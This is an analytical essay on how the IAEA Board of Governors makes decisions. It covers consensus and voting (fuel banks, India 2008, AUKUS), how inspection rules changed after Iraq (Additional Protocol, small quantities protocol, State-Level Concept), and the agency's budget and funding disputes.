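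In the late 1950s the Board met six or seven times a year, for a week at a time, and quarrelled about who should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. The Director General was an American and the first Chair a Czechoslovak. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, remarked that the Cold War was fiercer in the IAEA's boardroom than at the UN. According to *Looking back*, a 1987 article by Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, this changed in the 1960s. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, and Sigvard Eklund, the second Director General, steered the agency towards technical work. The Secretariat began to put proposals to the Board only after consultations had shown there would be a consensus. Apart from short meetings around the General Conference, the Board came to meet only twice a year, for two days each time. Between 1964 and 1971 the agency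 launched two comprehensive safeguards systems.

A decision passes by consensus if no member openly objects, even if some disagree with it. Mayhew records that when twelve governments finished the draft Statute in 1956, several said they would raise reservations later at the full conference, but none blocked the text. Governments in the minority can bargain over wording because the majority wants them not to object. In return, the majority gets a decision that no member has openly rejected, which is useful to an agency whose inspectors depend on states' cooperation. Consensus also lets a government allow a measure through without having to defend a yes vote at home.

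A country under criticism can exploit a lack of consensus on the Board. After the Board voted on Iran in September 2005, an Iranian negotiator complained that only 22 of the 35 members had voted in favour and said that only the West was concerned about Iran (*Iran: lack of consensus in IAEA governing board a rear step*, 2005). The second claim was wrong. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists Argentina, Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore among the 22.

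### What agreement costs: the fuel banks

The dispute over fuel banks shows how reaching consensus takes governments time and requires them to compromise on wording. A fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal suppliers cut them off for political reasons. A country that could count on the reserve would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which can also make material for weapons. Early proposals would have required countries to give up enrichment in return. Many developing countries objected, because the NPT promises its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

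Russia offered to hold 120 tonnes of this uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The Board considered the plan in June 2009 without approving it, and further talks before the September meeting achieved little. In November Russia asked for a vote, and the plan passed by 23 to 8, with 3 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against. The IAEA (2009) announced that the Board had adopted the resolution by vote but did not release the tally, which a diplomat gave to Horner for *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

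In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million for a second plan, a reserve that the IAEA itself would own. Governments had pledged the remaining $100 million by March 2009, but the Board did not approve the plan until December 2010. Some governments had complained that Russia's plan left them too little time, and a European diplomat quoted in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* said the United States "took some hints" from the vote on that plan. The American side spent months explaining the new proposal and accepted a text stating that a country could use the bank without giving up its right to develop its own fuel cycle.

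The second plan passed by 28 to 0, with 6 abstentions. AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported that Pakistan stayed away to dissociate itself from the project. Part of the improvement was luck, since three of the 2009 opponents, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, had left the Board. But the other five were still members, and none of them voted against the plan.

The supporters accepted a less explicit text to get this result. Washington wanted the bank to discourage countries from enriching uranium, but the document stated that their right to do so was intact. Governments could therefore support it for different reasons, as a State Department official acknowledged. It is less clear whether the wording weakened the bank. The incentive to buy fuel instead of making it did not depend on countries giving up the right to enrich, and a text requiring them to do so would probably have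 lost votes.

### India in 2008

The Board approved a safeguards agreement with India by consensus on 1 August 2008, although the case was at least as divisive as the fuel banks. India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. The agreement was a step in a deal with the United States to reopen nuclear trade with India. Under that deal, India would keep its weapons programme and put only some of its reactors under safeguards. Governments that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear technology had good reason to object.

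Tariq Rauf, who headed the agency's office for verification and security policy at the time, seems to describe this episode in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (2024). He writes that several ambassadors faced "career ending threats" if they did not support a safeguards agreement for a state outside the NPT, and that some of them came to his office hoping for sympathy. He does not name the state, but the description fits India. He also says that a Chair of the Board was recalled and dismissed under outside pressure after the Chair's delegation abstained on an important safeguards resolution.

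These recollections come from one man's opinion article, which gives no names and cites no documents. If they are right, the consensus on India owed as much to pressure as to compromise, and nobody outside the room could tell. A recorded vote would at least have shown which governments were unwilling.

### Do the groups vote together?

The main decisions on subjects other than Iran, Israel and Ukraine were:

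| Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Governments that did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | At most 29 | 2 | 4 | China and Libya against; India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31 | 0 | 2 | Cuba and Russia abstained |
| India's safeguards agreement, August 2008 | Consensus | – | – | None openly |
| Russian fuel reserve, November 2009 | 23 | 8 | 3 | Eight developing countries against; India, Kenya and Turkey abstained |
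| IAEA fuel bank, December 2010 | 28 | 0 | 6 | Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela against |

Comparing the votes on the fuel bank and on Syria is a simple way to test whether each group's members vote together, because the same 35 governments voted both times, about six months apart, on unrelated subjects.

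| Position on the fuel bank | For the Syria resolution | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For (28) | 17 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Abstained (6) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Absent (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Western states and their Asian allies voted together on both the fuel bank and Syria, while the developing countries split each time. Cameroon, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported both resolutions. Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger and Peru backed the fuel bank and abstained on Syria, while Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Tunisia abstained on both. Countries' individual interests explain some of these votes better than group membership does. The Emirates were building a nuclear power programme with help from some of the countries behind the Syria resolution. India said in explaining its vote for the fuel bank that it hoped to take part as a supplier. Two votes are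 a small sample, and the Board's many consensus decisions provide no such evidence.

Russia and China have sided with each other less consistently than their recent record suggests. In 1993 the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. China voted against, according to *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993), while Russia joined Britain and the United States in calling on North Korea to comply. When the Board voted on North Korea again in 2003, Russia abstained but China did not, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12*. Both countries supported the two fuel banks and opposed the Syria resolution.

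China's conduct in 1993 also shows that a vote in the Board carries less risk than one in the Security Council. No country has a veto in the Board, so China could vote no there without stopping the resolution. When the Security Council voted on North Korea that May, China could have vetoed the resolution by voting no. It abstained, and the resolution passed 13 to 0, with 2 abstentions (UN Security Council, 1993).

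### The agenda as a battleground: AUKUS

A government without the votes to pass a resolution still has the right to put a subject on the agenda. The Board can delete the item when it meets, but only by majority vote, and governors may hesitate to take away a right they want for themselves. China has used this right since 2021 to keep AUKUS on the agenda, where it remained in March 2026.

The dispute concerns Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which allows a country without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives. In practice this means fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. No country without nuclear weapons has yet operated one. Canada considered buying some in 1987 but never concluded arrangements with the agency. Australia's arrangement with the agency will therefore set a precedent, which directly affects Brazil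 because it is developing its own submarine.

Australia, Britain and the United States want Australia to work out the details of the arrangement with the Secretariat and then bring the result to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that might let the Board simply take note of it. Their critics want open talks among all interested members, followed by the Board's "approval", which would require the Board to decide. According to Rauf's notes from two meetings on the subject in July 2024, Britain said that involving other states would politicise the process. The United States rejected the claim that the Board had always developed new safeguards approaches by consensus.

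Developing countries did not all oppose the West. Brazil agreed with Australia that one set of rules could not fit every submarine programme, and said that the existing safeguards provisions were enough. Rauf sides with the critics on procedure. He argues that the Secretariat has too little experience of naval reactors to settle the terms alone, and that countries could agree on a common framework first and adapt it to each submarine later. This seems a reasonable answer to Brazil and Australia's objection, but it would also give China and Russia a part in negotiating Australia's terms, which the AUKUS governments want to avoid.

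An agenda item obliges the three AUKUS governments to defend their submarine plan repeatedly and gives undecided members time to form a view before any arrangement reaches the Board, but it cannot stop the plan. If an arrangement comes to a vote, the rules favour the AUKUS side, which could win with well under half the Board as long as enough of the other members abstained.

### Votes or vetoes?

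Rauf thinks the Board has lost its technical focus. He says governors from foreign ministries bring outside conflicts into Board meetings and argue in factions, and he wants a return to the spirit of Vienna. Many diplomats would agree that a vote hardens positions, because it forces governments to publicly take sides in a quarrel that may have little to do with nuclear technology.

But the history suggests that votes result from divisions on the Board rather than cause them. The Board was bitterly divided in the 1950s because the United States and the Soviet Union were, and it became calmer once their views on safeguards converged. Avoiding votes would not have calmed it in the same way. Consensus also does not keep politics out of decisions, if Rauf's own story about the threatened ambassadors is accurate.

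On most of the Board's business, a governor can block a decision only as long as the majority keeps seeking consensus. Any governor can ask for a vote, and a simple majority can close a debate that opponents are trying to prolong. Russia waited through two meetings for agreement on its fuel reserve, then used its majority to win a vote. On questions that need a two-thirds vote, such as the budget, a minority of twelve can block a decision, so the majority has to bargain.

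A decision on a fuel reserve could wait another year with little harm, but Syria had already delayed the inspectors for three years, and waiting for consensus would have rewarded it for doing so. Russia and China could already veto any action by the Security Council in New York, and a formal consensus rule would have let either of them block the Board's finding in Vienna too.

The fuel banks are the best evidence that the Board can vote without ruining the chance of later agreement. Russia insisted on a vote on the first plan in 2009. A year later, the sponsors of the second plan had consulted more widely and written a more reassuring text, and five governments that had voted against the first plan let the second pass.

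## How the Board changes the rules of inspection

A government that disliked the fuel banks could choose not to use them. Inspection rules are harder to agree on, because most governors represent countries that will be inspected under them. The Board also cannot rewrite the rules by itself, because each country's duties are set out in its own agreement with the agency, and changing an agreement takes the consent of both parties. The Board can interpret the existing agreements, approve a new model text for governments to sign, or let the Secretariat work differently within the existing terms. It has done all three since 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to build nuclear weapons.

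### What inspectors could see before 1991

The standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons dates from April 1971, when the Board approved a model text by consensus. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that the agreement's negotiators saw getting nuclear material as the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they concentrated on keeping track of it. Inspectors checked at intervals that no "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, had gone missing. On routine visits they could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside plants the country had declared.

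Specialists call a declaration "correct" if everything in it is accounted for and "complete" if nothing is missing. The agreements obliged the agency to check both but gave it few ways to look for material a government had left out, so in practice it checked for correctness and largely took completeness on trust.

Iraq took advantage of this at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory there, and inspectors visited them. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested ways of enriching uranium. Iraq also had larger secret plants in other parts of the country. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave the agency's inspectors much wider powers in Iraq.

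Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the rules had never required it to report some of what it hid. It did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate it produced at Al Qaim, because the agreement did not require reports on uranium that was not yet pure enough for making fuel. Neither Iraq nor its suppliers had to tell the agency about imported equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Iraq was also building several large plants, which it did not have to report until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

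The agency had the right to ask for a "special inspection" outside the usual places. But governments had come to see such a request as an accusation, which the Director General could make only with compelling evidence. At least one government suspected the enrichment site at Tarmiya before the war, and others were intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges, but none of them told the agency where to look.

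### Quick repairs, 1992–93

The Board began with what the existing agreements allowed. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, adding that they "should only occur on rare occasions". The Secretariat had also wanted the Board to recognise that the agency could use intelligence from governments. The Board's compromise left this out, and Germany and Belgium complained on the record about the omission.

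North Korea soon tested both points. In 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, demanded a special inspection of two sites there and showed the Board American satellite photographs to explain why. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the governors were "stunned to silence", but they accepted the photographs as evidence. The use of intelligence thus became established through a single urgent case, without agreed rules.

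At the same 1992 meeting, the Board asked governments to report new nuclear plants much earlier. The Secretariat wanted design information as soon as a government decided to build. Germany, Canada, Egypt and Cuba objected that nobody could know so early which details mattered, and Brazil suggested handing over the information in stages. The Secretariat revised its proposal to follow Brazil's suggestion and the Board approved it, although each country still had to amend its own arrangements with the IAEA.

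Trade in nuclear goods was more contentious. The Secretariat first proposed that countries report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. A year later, the proposal covered only voluntary reporting of exports and imports, with no right of inspection. Developing countries also distrusted the list of equipment to report, which came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries to which they did not belong. They insisted that the Board approve any change to the list.

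### Programme 93+2 and the negotiating committee

In 1993 the agency's outside advisers on safeguards recommended much bigger changes, including environmental sampling and wider access for inspectors. Germany worried that the agency would look like an "international police force". The Secretariat responded with a two-year study, called "Programme 93+2" because it began in late 1993. A small team estimated the cost of the ideas, examined their legal basis and organised field trials in twelve countries.

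The legal question was whether the agency could give itself the new powers by interpreting the old agreements broadly. It had a duty to check for undeclared material, so it arguably had the right to do whatever that duty required. Spain favored this argument and suggested that the Board or the General Conference could declare an interpretation. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading, and France, speaking for the European Union, said that anything beyond the existing agreements needed each country's explicit consent. The Secretariat sided with the cautious governments, saying it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, since each was a contract with another party.

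In March 1995 the Board endorsed the principle that safeguards should verify completeness as well as correctness. The Secretariat then divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 covered measures it already had the authority to use, such as analysing satellite images, monitoring equipment remotely and taking samples wherever inspectors already had access. In June the Board took note of the plan and urged governments to cooperate. These methods are now routine. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua.

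Part 2 contained the measures that needed new authority, and governments had already begun to trim them. Between February and May 1995 the Secretariat dropped a demand for information about military and industrial sites near nuclear ones. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might face inspection. The Secretariat assured governments that it did not expect to ask for access to such manufacturers.

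By June 1996 the main complaint was unfairness. Of the 32 governments that spoke in the Board's debate, 28 asked whether the new rules would apply to everyone. Countries with large civilian industries did not want burdens that the nuclear-weapon states escaped. The United States, Britain and France promised to accept some of the measures at home, and Russia was willing to consider doing so. China refused at the time. The Americans wanted the Board to adopt the Secretariat's draft immediately, but after twelve hours of debate the Board created a committee, open to all members, to negotiate the text.

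Committee 24, the Board's twenty-fourth, met from July 1996 to April 1997. According to the second volume of the review (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the Model Additional Protocol went through six complete drafts, three by the Secretariat and three by the committee's Chair. One dispute concerned countries whose constitutions protected private companies from government demands. The committee settled it by requiring governments only to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain certain information. The Board approved the protocol without changes on 15 May 1997.

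### What the Protocol adds, and who refuses it

The Additional Protocol is a separate legal agreement that a country signs on top of its safeguards agreement. It is meant to let the agency give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). A country with a Protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research, exports and the manufacture of specialised equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also ask to go elsewhere in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Brazil and China had wanted to limit such requests to inconsistencies.

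Under these rules, Iraq would have had to report its uranium production at Al Qaim, and inspectors could have entered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. The secret plants elsewhere would still have been difficult to find. The Protocol gives inspectors more clues and makes them easier to follow up, but someone still has to notice them.

By 30 June 2025, 144 countries had a Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a country's nuclear material. The other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT, whose protocols vary. The United States accepted every measure in the model, while Russia and China accepted only those relevant to their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

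In March 2009 only six NPT members without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no Protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since brought one into force. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran applied its Protocol provisionally but stopped in February 2021, according to ABC 17 News. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed by the end of 2024. Egypt has long objected to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the NPT, and Brazil has linked new commitments to progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers.

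These countries are within their rights, because the Protocol is voluntary, but they include several whose nuclear work most needs the extra scrutiny. Many of the countries that have signed have almost nothing to inspect, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much difference the Protocol has made.

### Small quantities, and a committee without results

Safeguards have a different gap in countries with little or no nuclear material. Since the 1970s, many of these countries have had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the standard safeguards agreement. Under the original text, a country could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, roughly enough for one bomb after enrichment, without sending regular accounts or receiving inspectors. The IAEA had no practical way to check that the country still qualified.

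In September 2005 the Board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system and approved a new one. Under the new text, countries that have a nuclear plant, or have decided to build one, no longer qualify for a protocol. The others must report what they hold and accept inspections if the agency asks for them. But the Board could change only the standard text, so each country with an old protocol had to agree to replace it. According to the IAEA, fifteen countries still had the original version at the end of 2024, and eleven a year later. The agency refuses to draw any safeguards conclusion for these countries, and it has almost no other way to press them to change.

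A broader effort in the same period began in 2004, when President George W. Bush proposed a special committee on safeguards and verification. The Board created one in June 2005 with a two-year mandate, but its members could not agree on any recommendations, and it lapsed in 2007. The committee had no draft protocol to negotiate from, and it met while the Board was bitterly divided over Iran, so any proposal for tougher inspections looked like a move in that dispute.

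### How the State-Level Concept works

The State-Level Concept also goes back to Iraq, where analysts could make sense of the weapons programme only by combining evidence from many sites. Under the concept, the Secretariat plans inspections for a country as a whole instead of applying the same checklist to each plant. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes the term as a new name for an established practice.

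Analysts start with what the agency knows about a country from its declarations, earlier inspections, trade data, scientific papers, satellite images and other governments. They then carry out an "acquisition path analysis", which lists every technically plausible way for the country to obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting spent fuel from a reactor, misusing a declared enrichment plant or building a secret one. For each path, they estimate how long the steps would take with the country's existing industry and skills. The Board saw an early chart of such paths from Programme 93+2 in 1994. India's delegate said it "looked very impressive" but warned that the agency might misuse intelligence.

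The analysts next set technical objectives for what inspectors need to detect on each path and how quickly. If a path depends on spent fuel, for example, inspectors need to notice missing fuel before the country could extract plutonium from it. Short and easy paths get priority. Planners then choose measures such as cameras, seals, random visits or environmental samples to meet the objectives within the limits of the country's agreements.

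Two imaginary countries, A and B, each have one power reactor of the same design. Under the older approach, inspectors check the spent fuel at each reactor every three months, for a total of eight visits a year.

- Country A has an Additional Protocol and no laboratory that can separate plutonium. Analysts think it would need three years to build one secretly, and inspectors have good access to look for signs of it. They reduce the visits to one scheduled and one random visit a year.
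- Country B has no Protocol, but it has shielded laboratories where its scientists once separated a little plutonium. Analysts think it could process diverted fuel in four months. Inspectors keep the four visits to its reactor and use the two saved in country A to check the laboratories.

The agency still makes eight visits, but two are now in A and six in B. Its advisers had suggested a similar trade in 1993, when they asked whether a better ability to detect secret plutonium plants could replace some routine checks of spent fuel. This saves money and puts inspectors where they are most useful. But country B, which has broken no rule and has the same reactor as A, receives three times as many visits because of estimates made in Vienna.

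To reduce inspections as it did in country A, the agency normally first has to reach the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This requires a Protocol as well as a comprehensive agreement, and an evaluation that finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. The United Arab Emirates received this conclusion for the fourth year running, Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report, gives the figures for 2025:

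| Agreements in force | What the agency concluded for 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful use | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful use | 32 |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | No conclusion | 11 |
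| Agreements for particular plants or materials (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful use | 3 |
| Nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |

Iran, which the agency assesses separately, brings the total to 190. Another three NPT members had no safeguards agreement in force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four such members a year earlier: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

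### Russia's objections, 2012–14

In 2010 the safeguards department presented a long-term plan that included extending the State-Level Concept to all countries. Nobody seriously challenged the concept until Russia did in 2012, for reasons the Arms Control Association found "not entirely apparent". That December, Hibbs (2012) thought the dispute was unlikely to end by mid-2013 (*Russia's Safeguards Problem*), and it lasted well beyond then.

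The Secretariat's vocabulary had made things worse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), some governments could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were the same thing. They also asked whether the concept would apply to countries with nuclear weapons, and whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for how it would treat everyone else.

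Russia's first worry was the use of intelligence from other governments. If it helps analysts decide where to send inspectors, a country with large intelligence services can influence the choice, honestly or not. The Board had accepted American photographs in 1993, but they concerned two sites, and the Director General had shown them to the governors. In routine planning, the Board does not see the evidence behind each decision. The agency can reduce the risk by checking tips against its own findings, but outsiders have to trust that it does.

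Russia also complained of discrimination, since countries with the same obligations would receive different treatment. The Secretariat answered that it considers technical factors, such as a country's fuel cycle and the kind of agreement it has, and applies the same method to everyone. This is a good answer up to a point, because identical checklists also led to unequal treatment. Most inspectors went to countries with many reactors, whether or not those countries were hard to monitor. But estimating that a country needs four months rather than twelve to separate plutonium involves judgement, and the country has an obvious interest in disputing the estimate.

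The most basic objection was that the Board had never approved the concept. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative to the agency, accepted that the Board authorises the Director General to implement an agreement when it approves one. But he argued in his *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) that the agency's governing organs could still "set core parameters of such implementation", and that this mattered more once safeguards became "tailor-made for each State". He had a point about accountability, but if governors could set those parameters country by country, they could also bargain for lighter inspections of their friends. It would be safer for the Board to approve a general method and leave its application to the staff.

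In 2012 the General Conference asked for a report on the state-level concept. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) invited the Board only to "take note" of it, and governments responded with a long list of questions. After another year of consultations, the Secretariat issued a supplementary report, IAEA (2014), which said that the concept stayed within the existing legal framework.

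In September 2014 the Board took note of this second report rather than approving the concept, which let it keep its habit of consensus. Delegates at the General Conference then bargained over the annual safeguards resolution, to which Brazil proposed adding a paragraph based on the report, according to the meeting record in IAEA (2014). The Secretariat kept its method, but the final resolution recorded several of its assurances, which critics could cite later: the concept would create no new rights or duties, would not replace the Additional Protocol, and would involve close consultation with the countries concerned.

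That compromise still governs the practice in 2026. The Secretariat plans inspections country by country, and the Board has neither endorsed the concept nor told the Secretariat to stop using it. The underlying disagreement has continued since the reports. Hibbs (2020) wrote that the United States and Russia had been growing further apart on nuclear verification for about a decade, separately from their disputes over Iran and the Middle East.

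### Why 1997 succeeded

Rosenthal and colleagues put American leadership first among the reasons the Protocol negotiations succeeded. The US Department of Energy paid for their study, so some caution is sensible, but the case of Germany supports their view. Germany resisted the new measures because of the cost to its industry, and according to a German researcher they cite, it took a telephone call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change its position. The study also credits Blix and his staff, and the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves.

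Timing also helped. Iraq had just lost a war and had no influence over the talks, while South Africa, China and France had recently joined the NPT. Governments could agree that the old system had failed without condemning a friendly country. Neither the committee of 2005–07 nor the Secretariat in 2012 had that advantage.

But the form of the decision probably mattered just as much. A government could approve the Model Protocol in 1997 without ever signing one, and Brazil and Egypt still have not signed. The small quantities decision of 2005 worked the same way, and it passed during the dispute over Iran without any shock comparable to Iraq. The State-Level Concept, however, would affect inspections in every country with a safeguards agreement, whether or not the government consented, so a government that disliked it had to oppose it in the Board. It was also already in use when it reached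 the governors, and they had no draft text whose clauses they could negotiate.

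## Who pays, and what the money buys

The Board has never endorsed the State-Level Concept, but it votes on funding for the inspections planned under that concept. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, which members must pay. The agency's plans for the year cost a total of €759 million. Voluntary contributions have to cover most of the difference, and the agency still had no donors for €188 million of it when the document was published.

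### How governments settle the budget

The Director General's staff draft a programme and budget for two years at a time. Because the Statute requires annual estimates, governments have to revisit the second year's figures in an "update". In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment allowing two-year budgets, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect. The IAEA (2025) still listed the amendment among the documents for the 2025 Conference.

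Governments began discussing the 2027 budget update informally in February 2026, when the Group of 77 (2026) promised to keep "engaging constructively". They discussed it again in May in the Programme and Budget Committee, which prepares the Board's decision. The Board then recommends a text, and the General Conference votes on it in September.

The two-thirds rule for the budget applies in the General Conference as well as in the Board. On the Board of 2025–26, members of the Group of 77 held 18 seats, while the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and the EU countries held 14. Twelve votes can block a budget, so neither group could pass one without votes from the other. Governments therefore usually bargain until no government objects, though none is very happy with the result. In May 2026 the EU (2026) warned that repeated budget freezes could not continue without harming the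 agency's work, but agreed to support the next freeze "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 (2026) said that the 2026–27 budget was already below what the agency needed.

The Secretariat had first proposed "zero real growth", under which the budget rises only with prices. Its formula combined a forecast of euro-area inflation with a correction of 1.8 percentage points, giving an increase of 3.8% a year. Governments insisted on "zero nominal growth" instead, which keeps the budget the same in euros. Compared with the proposal, the freeze costs the agency about €17 million in 2026 and about €34 million in 2027, when it misses both years' increases, for a total of €51 million. The Secretariat found savings of €4.4 million. By the agency's own measure of prices, its budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025.

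Almost three-quarters of the operating budget goes on staff, so the agency cannot absorb many such cuts without employing fewer people or paying them less. The table shows how the 2026 operating budget is divided. A further €6 million is budgeted for buildings and equipment.

| Programme | Regular budget (€ million) | Share of regular budget | Planned but unfunded (€ million) | Unfunded share of the programme's plans |
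|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% | 22.9 | 32% |
| Health, food, water and environment | 48.5 | 11% | 23.8 | 33% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 61.3 | 59% |
| Verification (mainly safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% | 40.2 | 19% |
| Policy and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 8.3 | 8% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | 3.0 | 9% |
| Total | 436.1 | 100% | 159.4 | 27% |

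The "unfunded" column lists work that the agency wants to do but the regular budget doesn't cover. The agency does it only if donors pay. The table leaves out the technical cooperation projects themselves, which have their own fund. The draft update for 2027 kept the regular budget at the same level.

### Who owes what

Members owe €439 million for 2026, after deducting interest and other small income. Under the Statute, the General Conference sets each country's share, guided by the principles the United Nations uses for its own budget. The UN's formula uses national income, population and debt, and assigns 22% to the United States and 20% to China, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*.

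The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's funding, or roughly $250 million a year, but have only two of the Board's 35 votes. The funding figures come from John Tilemann and John Carlson's *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026). Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei.

Poorer countries have paid less than their normal share of the safeguards bill since the 1970s, an arrangement known as "shielding". The bill was growing because of the NPT, and many developing countries had little or nothing to inspect. They thought safeguards served the security of richer states, so those states should pay more. Governments later agreed to phase out shielding.

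A simplified example shows how shielding works. Suppose that a country's normal share is 0.1% and that it pays only half its share of safeguards. Both figures are invented, but the budget is that of 2026:

- Verification costs €171.4 million. The country's normal share would be about €171,000, and the discount reduces this to €86,000.
- The rest of the members' bill is €267.6 million, of which the country pays its full share, about €268,000.
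- Its total bill is therefore about €353,000 instead of €439,000.

Countries without a discount make up the missing €86,000, which raises the shares of the largest payers a little further. The sums are small for any one country, but shielding set a precedent that a member can pay a lower rate for safeguards and still have an equal vote on them.

### Four decades of zero growth

Tilemann and Carlson trace the zero-growth policy to the Geneva Group, an informal group of large, mainly Western contributors that has worked since the 1960s to restrain spending in international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system, regardless of what each organisation did, and it later moved to zero nominal growth.

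Governments made their main exception for the IAEA in 2003, when the Board agreed to a real budget increase over several years, mostly for safeguards. The package also raised the target for technical cooperation, which developing countries wanted in return. Governments later revised the 2023 budget upwards to offset part of a surge in inflation, but this only slowed the loss of purchasing power.

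The agency's work has grown in the meantime. It gained twenty members in the ten years to 2025. Since 1997 it has also had to apply Additional Protocols, which numbered 144 by mid-2025. In his foreword to the 2026–27 budget, Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities. The regular budget for verification was €171.4 million in 2025, and the plans for 2026 and 2027 contain the same figure.

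These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. A new member with no nuclear material adds little work, and cameras and the State-Level Concept let the agency make fewer routine visits. But a new reactor or enrichment plant needs inspecting for decades, and the agency is legally obliged to do this under its safeguards agreements. When the budget is frozen, the agency has to take the money from other work or find a donor.

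Zero growth also encourages governments to put off costs. The agency pays for the health insurance of its retired staff out of each year's budget and has set nothing aside for future bills, which it estimated at €409 million at the end of 2023. Its external auditors have recommended a long-term funding plan since 2013. Grossi has limited the costs, but the agency still has no such plan.

### Safeguards and technical cooperation

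Technical cooperation includes help with cancer treatment, crop breeding and the safe use of radiation. For many developing countries, it is the main practical benefit of membership. The Group of 77 wants the budget to treat the promotion of nuclear technology, safety and safeguards as equally important. But in the regular budget, verification receives €171.4 million, while the three programmes that mainly promote nuclear technology receive about €127 million combined.

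Voluntary money redresses the balance by adding to the funds for promotion. The agency expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects in 2026, which would double those funds. The total comprised €92.1 million in core funding, €35 million in extra money from donors, and €2 million from the countries receiving the help.

The division between compulsory and voluntary money goes back to the Statute of 1956. Article XIV obliges members to share the cost of staff, meetings, information, safeguards and the preparation of projects. The drafters expected charges to recipients and voluntary contributions to cover the materials and equipment used in projects. They presumably did not want every member to be able to claim unlimited nuclear aid from the industrial countries. Today the regular budget pays the €31.1 million cost of managing technical cooperation, and voluntary money pays for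 the projects.

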